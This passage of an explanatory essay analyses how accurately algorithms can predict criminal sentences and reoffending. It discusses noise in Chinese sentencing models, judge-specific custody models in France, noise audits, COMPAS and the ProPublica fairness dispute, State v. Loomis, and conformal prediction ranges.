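The eight sentences average 15 months and have a variance of 14, not far from the 11.70 that Jin and colleagues fitted for minor injuries. The average is 12 months when the victim struck first and 18 when the defendant did. Each is 3 months from 15, so the missing fact, who struck first, accounts for 3² = 9 of the 14. Each judge's average is 2 months from the average for that type of fight, which accounts for 2² = 4. Each day's sentence is 1 month from the judge's average for that type of fight, which accounts for the last 1.

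Recording who struck first would cut the remainder from 14 to 5, and adding the judge's name would cut it to 1. Only that 1 is irreducible, and even it would shrink if the judges' bad days could be predicted from something on record, such as the time of the hearing.

The accuracy ceiling rises more slowly than the variance falls, because the average error is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. For minor injuries, if the noise stays normally distributed and clipping changes little, the ceiling would move as follows.

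| Share of the fitted variance that better data remove | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| 25% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 95% |

Even if half of the fitted noise came from missing facts, recording all of them would raise the ceiling on accuracy by only about five points.

### The model's own mistakes

When researchers estimate noise from a fitted model, the estimate also includes the model's errors. One source of error is the constant η in the legal formula, which is the same for every defendant. Suppose the omitted facts justify adding 15% for one defendant and subtracting 5% for another. The formula adds 5% for both, so each prediction is off by 4.8 months on a 48-month subtotal. Errors of that size in every case would have a variance of 23, more than a quarter of the 84.13 fitted for serious injuries.

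The second Chinese team's results suggest that such mistakes are common. In *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, Dai and colleagues tested the legal formula and their hybrid on the same cases. The hybrid's counted errors were about 31% smaller for minor injuries and about half the size for serious ones. Much of what the formula missed was therefore predictable, whether the gain came from the neural network or the longer training.

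A model can also make the noise look too small by fitting the quirks of the cases it learns from. Rodger and colleagues argue that the error of their New Zealand assault model could never approach zero because judges' decisions are inconsistent. The model's average error was 6.05 months on the cases it had learned from and 11.76 months on new ones. An estimate of judges' inconsistency based on these errors would be nearly twice as large if it used the new cases.

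Jin and colleagues don't say which cases they used to estimate the noise. Their accuracy ceiling for minor injuries implies an average relative error of 16.4%, while the formula's error on new cases was as much as 22.5%. The gap could come from imperfect weights, or from estimating the noise on the training cases, which would make the ceiling too high.

### Facts that the record leaves out

One way to look for missing facts is to give a model more information and see whether its errors shrink. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) did this for American civil lawsuits, using a sample of 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in state and federal courts across 12 states. At each new filing, the model estimated the probability that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle.

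They took care to avoid leakage. The model saw only what was on the record at that point, and it learned from the earliest 80% of cases before they tested it on the rest. A language model first extracted facts from each document. The forecasting model then received 98 features, including how earlier cases with similar documents had ended and how often the judge and law firms had won or lost in comparable cases. ("Winning" for a judge means that plaintiffs won before that judge.)

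The forecasts were right for 61% of the documents in the test set. Always guessing settlement would have been right for 45%. A simpler model that used only basic information, such as the area of law, the type of court and the stage of the case, reached 58%, so the extra information added three percentage points.

The extra information helped most where the outcome was already fairly clear. Lera and colleagues sorted the documents into fifteen groups by how uncertain the full model was. In the most certain group, when the two models disagreed, the full one was right 90% of the time and the simple one 2%. In the most uncertain group, they were right about equally often. Among lawsuits of the same final length, the forecasts became no more certain as new filings came in.

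The most uncertain lawsuits that Lera and colleagues studied may be hard to predict because the law fails to settle them, or because the deciding facts lie outside the public record, in private negotiations or unfiled evidence. Their data cannot separate these explanations, so they do not conclude that the uncertainty is irreducible. They give no upper limit on accuracy, and treat the predictability they measured as a lower bound, since a model with more information could only do better. Some of the errors may also come from the labels, because they had to count a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when it appeared on the docket only as a dismissal.

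In sentencing too, if adding facts to a predictor doesn't improve it, this shows only that those facts didn't help that model. But the missing facts should be easier to find in sentencing than in a lawsuit. The parties to a lawsuit can settle for reasons that no judge ever hears, whereas a sentencing judge decides on the file and the hearing. A researcher with access to both could in principle record nearly everything the judge knew, including facts the court left out of its published judgment.

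The models may be missing the province where each case was tried, which may already be public. Province could matter because provincial courts in China write their own sentencing figures. A 2021 study by Wang Yuzhong and colleagues trained a separate model on each region's criminal cases, gave all the models the same cases and found significant differences between their predicted sentences. The 35 legal factors in the hybrid model don't include the province, and Dai and colleagues don't list the inputs to its neural network. If the models lack it, adding it would be an easy way to find out how much of the remaining error comes from regional policy.

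### What the judge's identity adds

The legal formula has no term for the judge, so a consistently harsh judge's extra months count as noise. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, tested how much learning one judge's habits improves a model's predictions. The study used child custody rulings from the French courts of appeal, which had the child live mainly with the mother in 67% of cases, mainly with the father in 22% and with both in 10%. French law lists factors for the judge to consider but gives them no weights, which leaves judges a great deal of discretion.

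Zambrano used 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. Thirteen presiding judges had each made more than 300 of these rulings. Zambrano trained a specialist model on each of these judges' rulings and a general model on the 11,975 rulings by the other judges. All the models received the same kinds of facts, such as what each parent asked for, where the child wanted to live and whether a parent had a history of abuse.

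The scores are F1 averaged over the three outcomes, so the rare shared arrangements count as much as the common outcome. The best specialist scored 92.85% on 63 rulings by one judge in Lyon, getting 60 right. The best general model scored 82.63%, but with a different method and on 2,376 rulings by other judges. In a second run, with a different balance of outcomes in the training data, the specialist's method got 57 of the 63 right and its F1 fell to 86.54%. The general model scored 88.59% on the same 63 rulings.

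Zambrano also tested the general model on each specialist's cases, which allows a fairer comparison. These are the averages over the thirteen judges in the second run.

| Method | Specialist models | General model, same rulings | Judges for whom the specialist did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.6% | 79.2% | 13 of 13 |
| XGBoost | 81.7% | 78.8% | 9 of 13 |
| Support vector classifier | 83.3% | 77.5% | 9 of 13 |

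The advantage is therefore about three to six points, not ten. It is still notable because the general model was trained on at least 14 times as many rulings as any specialist model.

Some of the advantage may have nothing to do with the judge. Siblings usually go to the same home, and Zambrano doesn't say whether all the children in a case were kept together in either the training or the test data. If they weren't, a specialist model could have predicted one child's ruling from a sibling's in its training data, while the general model was trained on neither. Most of the thirteen judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist model may have learned the habits of a court or the kinds of family that live there.

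Lera and colleagues found much less. In the lawsuits they studied, information about judges and law firms added little once the model had the record and the outcomes of similar cases. They point out that what the parties file may already reflect the judge's influence. A plaintiff's lawyer who knows the judge can choose arguments to suit them.

The law can also make the judge's identity unavailable. Since March 2019, France has prohibited anyone from reusing the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros. Zambrano's program therefore separated the names from the outcomes before analysis and replaced each name with a seven-letter dictionary word. The Lyon judge became "Orillon".

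Zambrano's pseudonyms let a researcher measure how much judges differ, but they don't let a lawyer look up the judge in a pending case. In France, the variance between judges is therefore partly predictable statistically, but a working predictor can't use it. A local lawyer might still recognise some of the judges, because Zambrano also publishes each one's city, years of service and number of cases.

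### A ceiling that needs no model

Researchers can calculate a ceiling on accuracy without fitting a model by running a noise audit, in which many judges sentence the same case. The average difference between two judges' sentences, D, limits how accurate any single prediction can be.

Suppose that the judges' sentences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best guess is the middle of the distribution, and its average error is √(2/π) × σ, or about 0.80σ. The difference between two randomly chosen judges is also normal, but its standard deviation is √2 times larger, so the average gap is about 1.13σ. Dividing one by the other gives

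average error of the best guess = D / √2

The five judges in the first table of the first section gave 42, 48, 51, 54 and 60 months. If the case is assigned twice at random, possibly to the same judge both times, the average gap between the two sentences is 6.72 months. Dividing by √2 gives 4.75 months, close to the 4.8-month average error of the best guess, 51 months.

If the sentences aren't normally distributed, the average error can be anywhere from D/2 to D. It is near D/2 when nearly all the judges agree and a few give extreme sentences, and it equals D when they split evenly between two sentences.

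In the American audit that Clancy and colleagues published in 1981, the average sentence was seven years, and two judges sentencing the same case differed by more than three and a half years on average. If that gap were exactly 3.5 years and sentences were normally distributed, the best possible prediction would have an average error of about 2.5 years, or 35% of the average sentence, so the ceiling on accuracy would be about 65%. With a gap of 3.8 years, the ceiling would be about 62%. Without the assumption of normality, the ceiling for a gap of 3.5 years could be anywhere between 50% and 75%.

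These percentages divide the average error by the average sentence. RA divides each error by the sentence in that case, so it would probably be lower, because errors on short sentences would count for more. RA would be undefined for any offender who got probation with no prison term.

The audit also shows how much a predictor could gain by taking the judge into account. If it included each judge's average severity (21 points of the variance) and reactions to the facts on the cards (about 23), only about 11 of the 55 points of noise would remain, and its ceiling would rise from about 65% to about 84%. That gain is an upper limit, because some of the apparent reactions may be occasion noise that happened to line up with a fact.

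### Why the Chinese ceilings are so much higher

The width of the legal range explains much of the difference. The American judges could choose anything from no prison to decades, while a Chinese court sentencing for a minor injury must normally stay between 6 and 36 months. If Chinese judges ignored the facts and drew a term at random from that range, with every length equally likely, the best guess, about 15 months, would still have an RA of 58%. For serious injuries, with a range of 36 to 120 months, guessing about 66 months would score 71%. Judges who sentenced this way would therefore be about as predictable, on this scale, as the federal judges in the audit.

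The audit also probably overstates the noise in American courts. In real caseloads from 1986–87, Anderson and colleagues found a gap between judges of 17% of the mean sentence, or perhaps 27% with pattern noise included. Dividing these figures by √2 and subtracting the results from 100% gives accuracy ceilings of 88% and 81%. Under the mandatory guidelines, the same calculation gives 92% and 87%.

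The Chinese figure for minor injuries is close to these. A standard deviation of 3.42 months implies that two courts given the same recorded facts would impose sentences about 3.9 months apart on average, or 23% of a typical sentence of 16.7 months. For serious injuries, the implied gap is about 10 months before clipping, but the three-year minimum hides much of it.

The two kinds of estimate measure slightly different things. The American comparisons capture differences between judges but not the effect of facts missing from the data, because random assignment spreads those facts evenly across judges. The Chinese estimate combines differences between judges, missing facts and the formula's mistakes, so the similar totals could have different causes.

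A noise audit in China could separate disagreement between judges from missing facts and the formula's mistakes. If judges who sentenced the same minor-injury file differed by 3.9 months on average, their disagreement would account for all of the fitted noise, and better records of the facts would not raise the ceiling on accuracy. If they differed by two months, their disagreement would have a variance of only about 3.1, or 27% of the fitted 11.70. Missing facts and the formula's mistakes would account for the rest, and a predictor that removed both could reach about 91%.

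### The ceiling changes with the measure

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on how researchers score the predictions. For a minor-injury case with a total of 12 months and the fitted noise, predicting 12 gives an average error of 2.73 months if clipping is ignored. That error is 23% of 12, so RA can reach about 77%.

RA with discretion counts errors within a margin, about 2.4 months here, as zero. About half of the errors fall inside the margin, but these are the small ones. The larger errors still contribute 2.13 months to the average, so the score rises only to about 82%. Applying the legal minimum and dividing by the actual sentence lowers both figures by two or three points.

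The same forecaster, with the same knowledge and the same noise, gets very different scores on the other measures.

| Measure | Score at a total of 12 months |
|---|---|
| Band accuracy | 50% |
| RA | 77% |
| RA with discretion | 82% |
| CAIL2018 | 87% |
| LawBench | 96% |

Band accuracy is low because 12 months is the boundary between two bands, so the sentence is equally likely to fall on either side. At 18 months, in the middle of a band, the same noise would allow 92% accuracy. The limit on R squared also depends on how much sentences vary across the whole caseload. It would be about 68% if their standard deviation were six months and about 82% if it were eight.

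The allowance for discretion is large enough to explain how the hybrid could score above both plain-RA ceilings without refuting them. It raises the highest score by about five points at 12 months, and by about seven, from about 88% to 95%, for a serious injury with a total of 60 months.

The hybrid's score casts doubt on the noise variance of 25 that Dai and colleagues assumed in training. With that much noise, the sentence in a minor-injury case would have to total about 21 months for even a forecaster who knew the true weights to reach the hybrid's 86.66%. If typical sentences in their data are nearer to 17 months, as they seem to be in Jin and colleagues' data, either the noise must be smaller than they assumed or the model must be getting information about the sentence from outside the facts.

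## Risk-assessment tools such as COMPAS predict something else

Judges' inconsistency limits how accurately an algorithm can predict sentences, but the accuracy of a risk-assessment tool is limited by the uncertainty of a person's future, which researchers cannot measure by giving the same file to more judges.

### What a COMPAS score means

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the 1990s. Defendants answer questions after arrest, and the software combines their answers with their criminal records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports 137 questions, including whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs.

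A COMPAS report has two parts, according to *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruling on its use in sentencing. One part lists needs, such as housing or drug treatment. The other gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of misconduct before trial, any new offence and a violent offence. The company behind COMPAS keeps the formula secret, but according to its guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of facts that can change, such as drug use.

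COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities. A score of 8 means that a person is in the eighth decile of a comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) classes scores of 1 to 4 as low because they are below average, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

To turn a rank into a probability of rearrest, researchers have to track people and count new arrests. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) did this for the version of COMPAS that the state uses in probation. Police rearrested 9.1% of the people who scored 1 and 64.1% of those who scored 10. By risk level, they rearrested 16.9% of people labelled low, 32.7% of those labelled medium and 53.8% of those labelled high. Nearly half of the high-risk group therefore had no new arrest.

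Officials use the scores at most stages of a criminal case. COMPAS Core, described in equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), belongs to a software suite with modules for pretrial services, jails, probation, prisons and parole. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it for supervising offenders, and the scores then reached judges in the background reports that the department prepares before sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that judges in nine states were receiving the results of COMPAS or similar tools at sentencing.

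### The test in Broward County

The best-known test of COMPAS is ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016). ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. It matched their names and birth dates to the county's criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. It found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly chosen cases.

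The main comparison covered 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new arrest. The predictions were right for 4,716 people, or 65.4%. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 54.9%.

The errors fell differently on black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
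| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 67% |
| False positive rate: share of people without a new arrest who had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate: share of people with a new arrest who had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of people with a medium or high score who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have a medium or high COMPAS score. It also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get such a score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar records and later arrests. That comparison does not account for much of the information COMPAS uses, such as drug use, so it does not show that the formula would give different scores to two people who differed only in race.

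The forecasts of violence were much weaker. Angwin and colleagues reported that only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

### Why the error rates differ

Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups, a condition statisticians call predictive parity. In the table, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. ProPublica had looked at the false positive and false negative rates instead.

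Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool can satisfy both sides when the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. If 510 of 1,000 people reoffend and a tool flags 65% of those 510, it correctly flags about 332. If 61% of all the people it flags reoffend, it must flag about 543 in total, including about 212 who do not reoffend. Those 212 are 43% of the 490 people who do not reoffend.

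In a second group of 1,000, only 390 reoffend. If the tool again flags 65% of reoffenders, and 61% of the people it flags reoffend, it wrongly flags 162 of the 610 who do not, or 27%. Both percentages are the same for the two groups, but the false positive rates differ by 16 points. Making those rates equal while keeping the 61% in both groups would require the tool to miss far more reoffenders in the first group than in the second.

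A related proof covers tools that output probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- **Calibration.** Among people given a 30% risk, 30% reoffend, in each group.
- **Balance for reoffenders.** Their average score is the same in both groups.
- **Balance for everyone else.** Their average score is also the same in both groups.

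Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to the share that reoffends. If reoffenders have an average score of R and the others an average of N, then p × R + (1 − p) × N = p, which rearranges to

N / (1 − R) = p / (1 − p)

Balance makes R and N the same in both groups, so the left side is also the same. But the right side is 1.04 when 51% reoffend and 0.64 when 39% do. The equation can hold for both groups only if the tool predicts everyone perfectly, so that N is 0 and R is 1, or if the groups reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only when one of these two cases approximately holds.

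The dispute therefore exists only because reoffending is hard to predict. A better tool would reduce the conflict, but as long as any uncertainty remains, people have to choose which errors matter more.

Chouldechova calculated how the choice could affect punishment. Suppose a judge gives 24 months to everyone with a medium or high score and 12 months to everyone else. With the Broward error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants. That is the 12-month difference in sentences multiplied by the 21-point gap in false positive rates.

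Both proofs take the recorded reoffending rates as given, but the 51% and 39% are arrest rates. If half of each group committed a new crime, and police caught 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other, the recorded rates would be 40% and 30%. Scores calibrated to those arrests would be higher on average for the first group even though both groups reoffended at the same rate, and no test based on arrests would reveal the error.

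### Untrained people and a model with two facts

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted better than untrained people. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants and predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts about age, sex, the charge and the criminal record.

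Individual participants' predictions of recidivism were right about 62% of the time, and COMPAS's about 65%. When Dressel and Farid pooled the participants' answers about each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, according to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*. Their model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was also 67% accurate. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) presented this as matching a program that uses more than a hundred pieces of information.

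Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018), objected that the experiment had made the task easy. Participants saw only facts that help predict reoffending, while a real case file also contains many that don't. Participants also learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do. The researchers, several of whom worked for the federal courts' administration, added that COMPAS had been more accurate than the individual participants by a small but statistically significant margin.

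Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. Under conditions like those of the original study, they got nearly the same result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own simple statistical model. Without feedback, people's accuracy fell only to 62%.

The gap widened when reoffending was rare. In a set of Broward cases where 11% of defendants had a new arrest for violence, COMPAS was 89% accurate. Participants were 83% accurate with feedback and 60% without it, because they expected far too much violence even though the researchers had told them the true rate. Predicting no violent arrests at all would also have been 89% accurate, so COMPAS's accuracy here is no evidence that it can tell violent people from others.

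For this reason, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In a related test, Lin and colleagues ranked people by predicted risk and counted how many of the reoffenders were in the riskier half. In one state where 9% of people returned to prison or jail, participants given 15 facts about each person put 58% of the reoffenders in that half, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The figure was 74% for the LSI-R, another widely used risk-assessment tool, and 80% for the researchers' own model.

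These results support using a statistical tool over unaided guesses in realistic conditions, but they don't show that the tool has to be secret or complicated. *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026) compared methods on 6,172 people from ProPublica's data. A model that readers can inspect step by step reached an AUC of 0.71, while opaque models reached 0.70 to 0.72.

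Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and found a similar range. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, reported AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Studies of sentencing tools with more than 500 people reported AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75. The evidence that machine learning beats older statistical methods is mixed, perhaps because the inputs are usually a few simple facts, such as age and criminal record, with little complex structure to find.

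### The ceiling for a yes-or-no event

On the Broward data, COMPAS, the pooled participants and the simple models were all between 65% and 68% accurate. That looks like a limit, partly because of arithmetic.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 people with the same recorded facts have a new arrest. The forecaster cannot tell them apart. Answering "no" for all of them is right 70 times in 100. Answering "yes" for a random 30% of them is right only 58 times, because most of those "yes" answers land on people with no new arrest. If 70 of every 100 had a new arrest, the best answer would be "yes", also right 70 times. If a person's true risk is p, then

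highest accuracy = the larger of p and 1 − p

The ceiling is lowest, at 50%, when p is one-half. For a whole caseload, it is the average over everyone in it.

In the New York figures, each score covered about a tenth of the cases, so about 40% of people were rated low risk, 30% medium and 30% high.

| Risk level | Share of people | Share with a new arrest | Best answer | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
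| Low | 40% | 16.9% | No | 83.1% |
| Medium | 30% | 32.7% | No | 67.3% |
| High | 30% | 53.8% | Yes | 53.8% |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **33%** | | **70%** |

Someone who knew only the risk level could predict new arrests with at most about 70% accuracy. Predicting no new arrest for everybody would be 67% accurate, so knowing the level adds less than three percentage points. But high-risk people had new arrests more than three times as often as low-risk people, and that difference could still help a probation department decide whom to visit most often.

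More information can raise the limit on accuracy. Suppose half of the medium group had a risk of 60% and the other half 5.4%. The average would still be 32.7%, but a tool that could tell the halves apart would be right 77% of the time instead of 67%. When Lin and colleagues added ten facts on subjects such as work, schooling and drug use, their model ranked people better, though its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed. The methods tested in Broward may therefore be close to the limit for predictions from age and criminal record, but not for predictions from everything a court could know.

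### Why nobody can measure it directly

In the 1974 audit, fifty American judges all sentenced the same defendant on paper. But when a defendant is released, researchers see only one outcome, arrest or no arrest, so they have to estimate the probability of arrest from other people with similar facts.

That estimate cannot distinguish between two situations. If 30 of 100 similar people reoffend, each may have had a 30% chance of doing so, or 30 may have been certain to reoffend, for reasons nobody recorded, and the other 70 certain not to. The ceiling on accuracy is 70% in the first situation and 100% in the second for someone who knew those reasons. Both situations produce the same records, and COMPAS would look perfectly calibrated in either.

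Those records also count arrests instead of crimes. If a man is certain to commit another offence and police have a 40% chance of solving it, the best forecast of his arrest record is "no new arrest". That forecast is right about his record 60% of the time, but wrong about whether he reoffends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of events that depend less on policing, such as missing a court date.

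Detention creates another gap. People in jail have little chance of being arrested for a new crime outside, so researchers learn the outcomes only of people whom a judge released. If judges detain people because of warning signs that are not in the data, the people they release will be safer than the data suggest.

Differences between judges can fill part of this gap. Suppose clerks assign cases at random, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100 defendants while a lenient one releases 90. Ten of the people the strict judge releases are arrested again, as are 18 of those the lenient judge releases. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 people account for the extra 8 arrests, so their risk is about 40%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 bail study in which Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors used random assignment in a similar way. For people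 whom even the most lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg's group could only try out several assumptions about risk.

### Two tools and two percentages

The two kinds of tool differ in almost everything that determines their scores.

| | Sentence predictor | Risk-assessment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The number of months a court will impose | Whether a person will reoffend or miss court |
| Source of the true answer | The court's judgment | Arrest and court records, for people who were released |
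| Source of noise | Judges' disagreement, plus facts missing from the data | Chance events in a person's life, missing facts, and whether police solve the crime |
| What an error means | The court chose a different term, which may be better or worse than the predicted one | A person flagged as risky had no new arrest, or a person with a low score did |
| Whether using the tool changes the answer | A judge who sees the prediction may move towards it, which makes the tool look more accurate | Detention prevents the predicted event, treatment may make it less likely, and closer supervision may make an arrest more likely |

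Comparing COMPAS's 65% with the 83.61% that Jin and colleagues calculated for minor injuries therefore does not show which tool is more accurate. The 65% is the share of yes-or-no predictions that were right, while the 83.61% is the highest possible relative accuracy, a measure that counts near misses as partly right. A sentence predictor that missed every term by 16% of its length would have a relative accuracy of 84% but get no sentence exactly right.

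The 65% is also a score that COMPAS achieved, while the 83.61% is an estimated limit.

Comparing COMPAS's accuracy on two outcomes can mislead. Its 89% accuracy for violent arrests is no better than answering "no" for everyone, while its 65% accuracy for all arrests is ten points better than that constant guess. To judge a predictor, a court would need its score, the score of a constant guess and the highest score any predictor could reach, all on the same measure, but the last of these is missing for COMPAS in Broward County.

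### State v. Loomis

A case from La Crosse County, Wisconsin, was the legal test of COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. His background report included high COMPAS scores on all three scales. The trial judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and risk tools suggesting he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

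Loomis argued that the scores had violated his right to due process, or fair legal procedure. He said that he could not check a secret formula, that he was entitled to a sentence based on him as an individual instead of on group statistics, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

On 13 July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, with no dissents. It held that a judge may consider COMPAS within certain limits. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his record printed in the report and could argue that the scores were wrong. This is only a partial answer, because although he could have corrected the entry listing 12 earlier arrests, he could not find out how much those arrests had added to his score.

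The court accepted that a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. The Broward data support that view. According to ProPublica, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with that rating did, so the label overstated women's risk of reoffending.

The court allowed judges to use the scores to help divert low-risk people from prison, to assess whether someone can safely live under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision is safe. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The court called risk tools a "poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence because COMPAS was not designed to address punishment and deterrence, which are also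 purposes of sentencing.

Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must now carry a written warning of these limits and of five cautions:

- The company has used its trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
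- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tools need constant monitoring as populations change.
- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The trial judge had cited the risk tools as one reason for refusing probation although, according to the background report, scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison. The Supreme Court was satisfied because the judge later said the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. That statement is weak evidence, since people often don't know how much a number they have seen affected their decision.

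The court expected officials to update the cautions as research continued. A good validation study in Wisconsin could remove the caution that no such study existed, but not the caution that scores describe groups. The study would show how often people with a given score reoffend, but a defendant could still have a much higher or lower risk than others with the same score.

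## What a predictor near the ceiling can and cannot tell a judge

Wisconsin's warning that COMPAS scores describe groups, not individuals, would also apply to the best possible sentence predictor. Suppose a model reaches the accuracy ceiling for minor injuries in China, so that its predictions differ from real sentences only by the noise that Jin and colleagues fitted, which has a standard deviation of 3.42 months. It predicts 12 months for a defendant whom a judge is about to sentence. The usefulness of that prediction depends on how the judge uses it.

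### A range instead of a number

If many courts sentenced defendants with the same recorded facts, at least 95% of the terms would fall between 6 and 19 months. Normally distributed noise stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, which here means 6.7 months either way, and the legal minimum raises any shorter term to 6 months. That span is more than two-fifths of the legal range for a minor injury.

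| Prediction | Half of sentences | 80% of sentences | 95% of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months, minor injury | 10 to 14 | 8 to 16 | 6 to 19 |
| 24 months, minor injury | 22 to 26 | 20 to 28 | 17 to 31 |
| 60 months, serious injury | 54 to 66 | 48 to 72 | 42 to 78 |

A range helps a judge interpret a disagreement with the model. In a case where the model predicts 12 months, about one court in 14 would give 17 months or more, and fewer than two in 1,000 would give 22 or more. A judge who plans 17 months and sees only the prediction of 12 might suspect a mistake, without knowing how often courts go that high.

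A single number is even more misleading near the legal minimum. For the man whose total under the formula was 38.4 months, about 40% of courts would impose exactly 36 months, and 95% would impose between 36 and 54. Since 36 months is the only term in his range that a court can suspend, his chance of getting it probably matters more to him than the 38.4-month total.

*Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) lists the length of prison sentences among the predictions that need a valid measure of uncertainty. The ranges above assume normal noise and a model with the right weights. Conformal prediction, a method that needs neither assumption, takes the range from the model's errors on past cases. The survey *Are you sure?* (2026) describes the procedure:

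1. Researchers split the past cases into a training set and a calibration set.
2. They fit the model to the training set and measure its errors on the calibration set.
3. They sort those errors by size. With 247 calibration cases and a target of 95%, they take the 236th smallest, because 95% of 248 is 235.6.
4. The range for a new case is the prediction plus or minus that error.

If the 236th error is seven months, a prediction of 12 months has a range of 5 to 19 months, or 6 to 19 after clipping. Such ranges contain the actual sentence at least 95% of the time if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A change in the law breaks that condition, so the 95% guarantee does not hold for later cases when the ranges are built from errors made before July 2021, when China's new guidelines took effect.

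The 95% is also an average over all cases. A margin of seven months might be wider than necessary for routine assaults and too narrow for unusual ones, so separate margins for different kinds of case would be better. The margin includes the model's own mistakes and the effect of missing facts, so it doesn't measure the range of opinion among judges.

### Flagging unusual sentences

A court could also use the predictor to flag every sentence more than two standard deviations from its prediction. For minor injuries, that is a gap of more than 6.8 months. Normally distributed noise alone would cause the predictor to flag about 46 of every 1,000 sentences.

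Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 sentences also contain a mistake, such as a misread criminal record, that adds eight months. In cases with a typical total of 17 months, the alarm would flag about six of those ten, along with 45 sentences that contain no mistake. Only about one flag in eight would help an appeal court find a mistake. If the mistakes added four months, the alarm would flag only two of the ten.

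Someone who objects to noise would not count all 45 as false alarms, because some of those defendants got seven months more than usual only because of the judge they were assigned. But the alarm can't detect a bias that all judges share, since the prediction has the same bias. It also can't flag a short sentence when the prediction is 12 months, because the law normally rules out anything below 6.

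Meyer, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Flipping the Script on Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, built a more elaborate warning system from 57,080 US federal sentences imposed in 2016 and 2017. One model estimates the usual sentence from legally relevant facts, including the offence, the criminal record, the guideline range and any mandatory minimum. It accounted for 89% of the variation in sentence length in cases it was not trained on.

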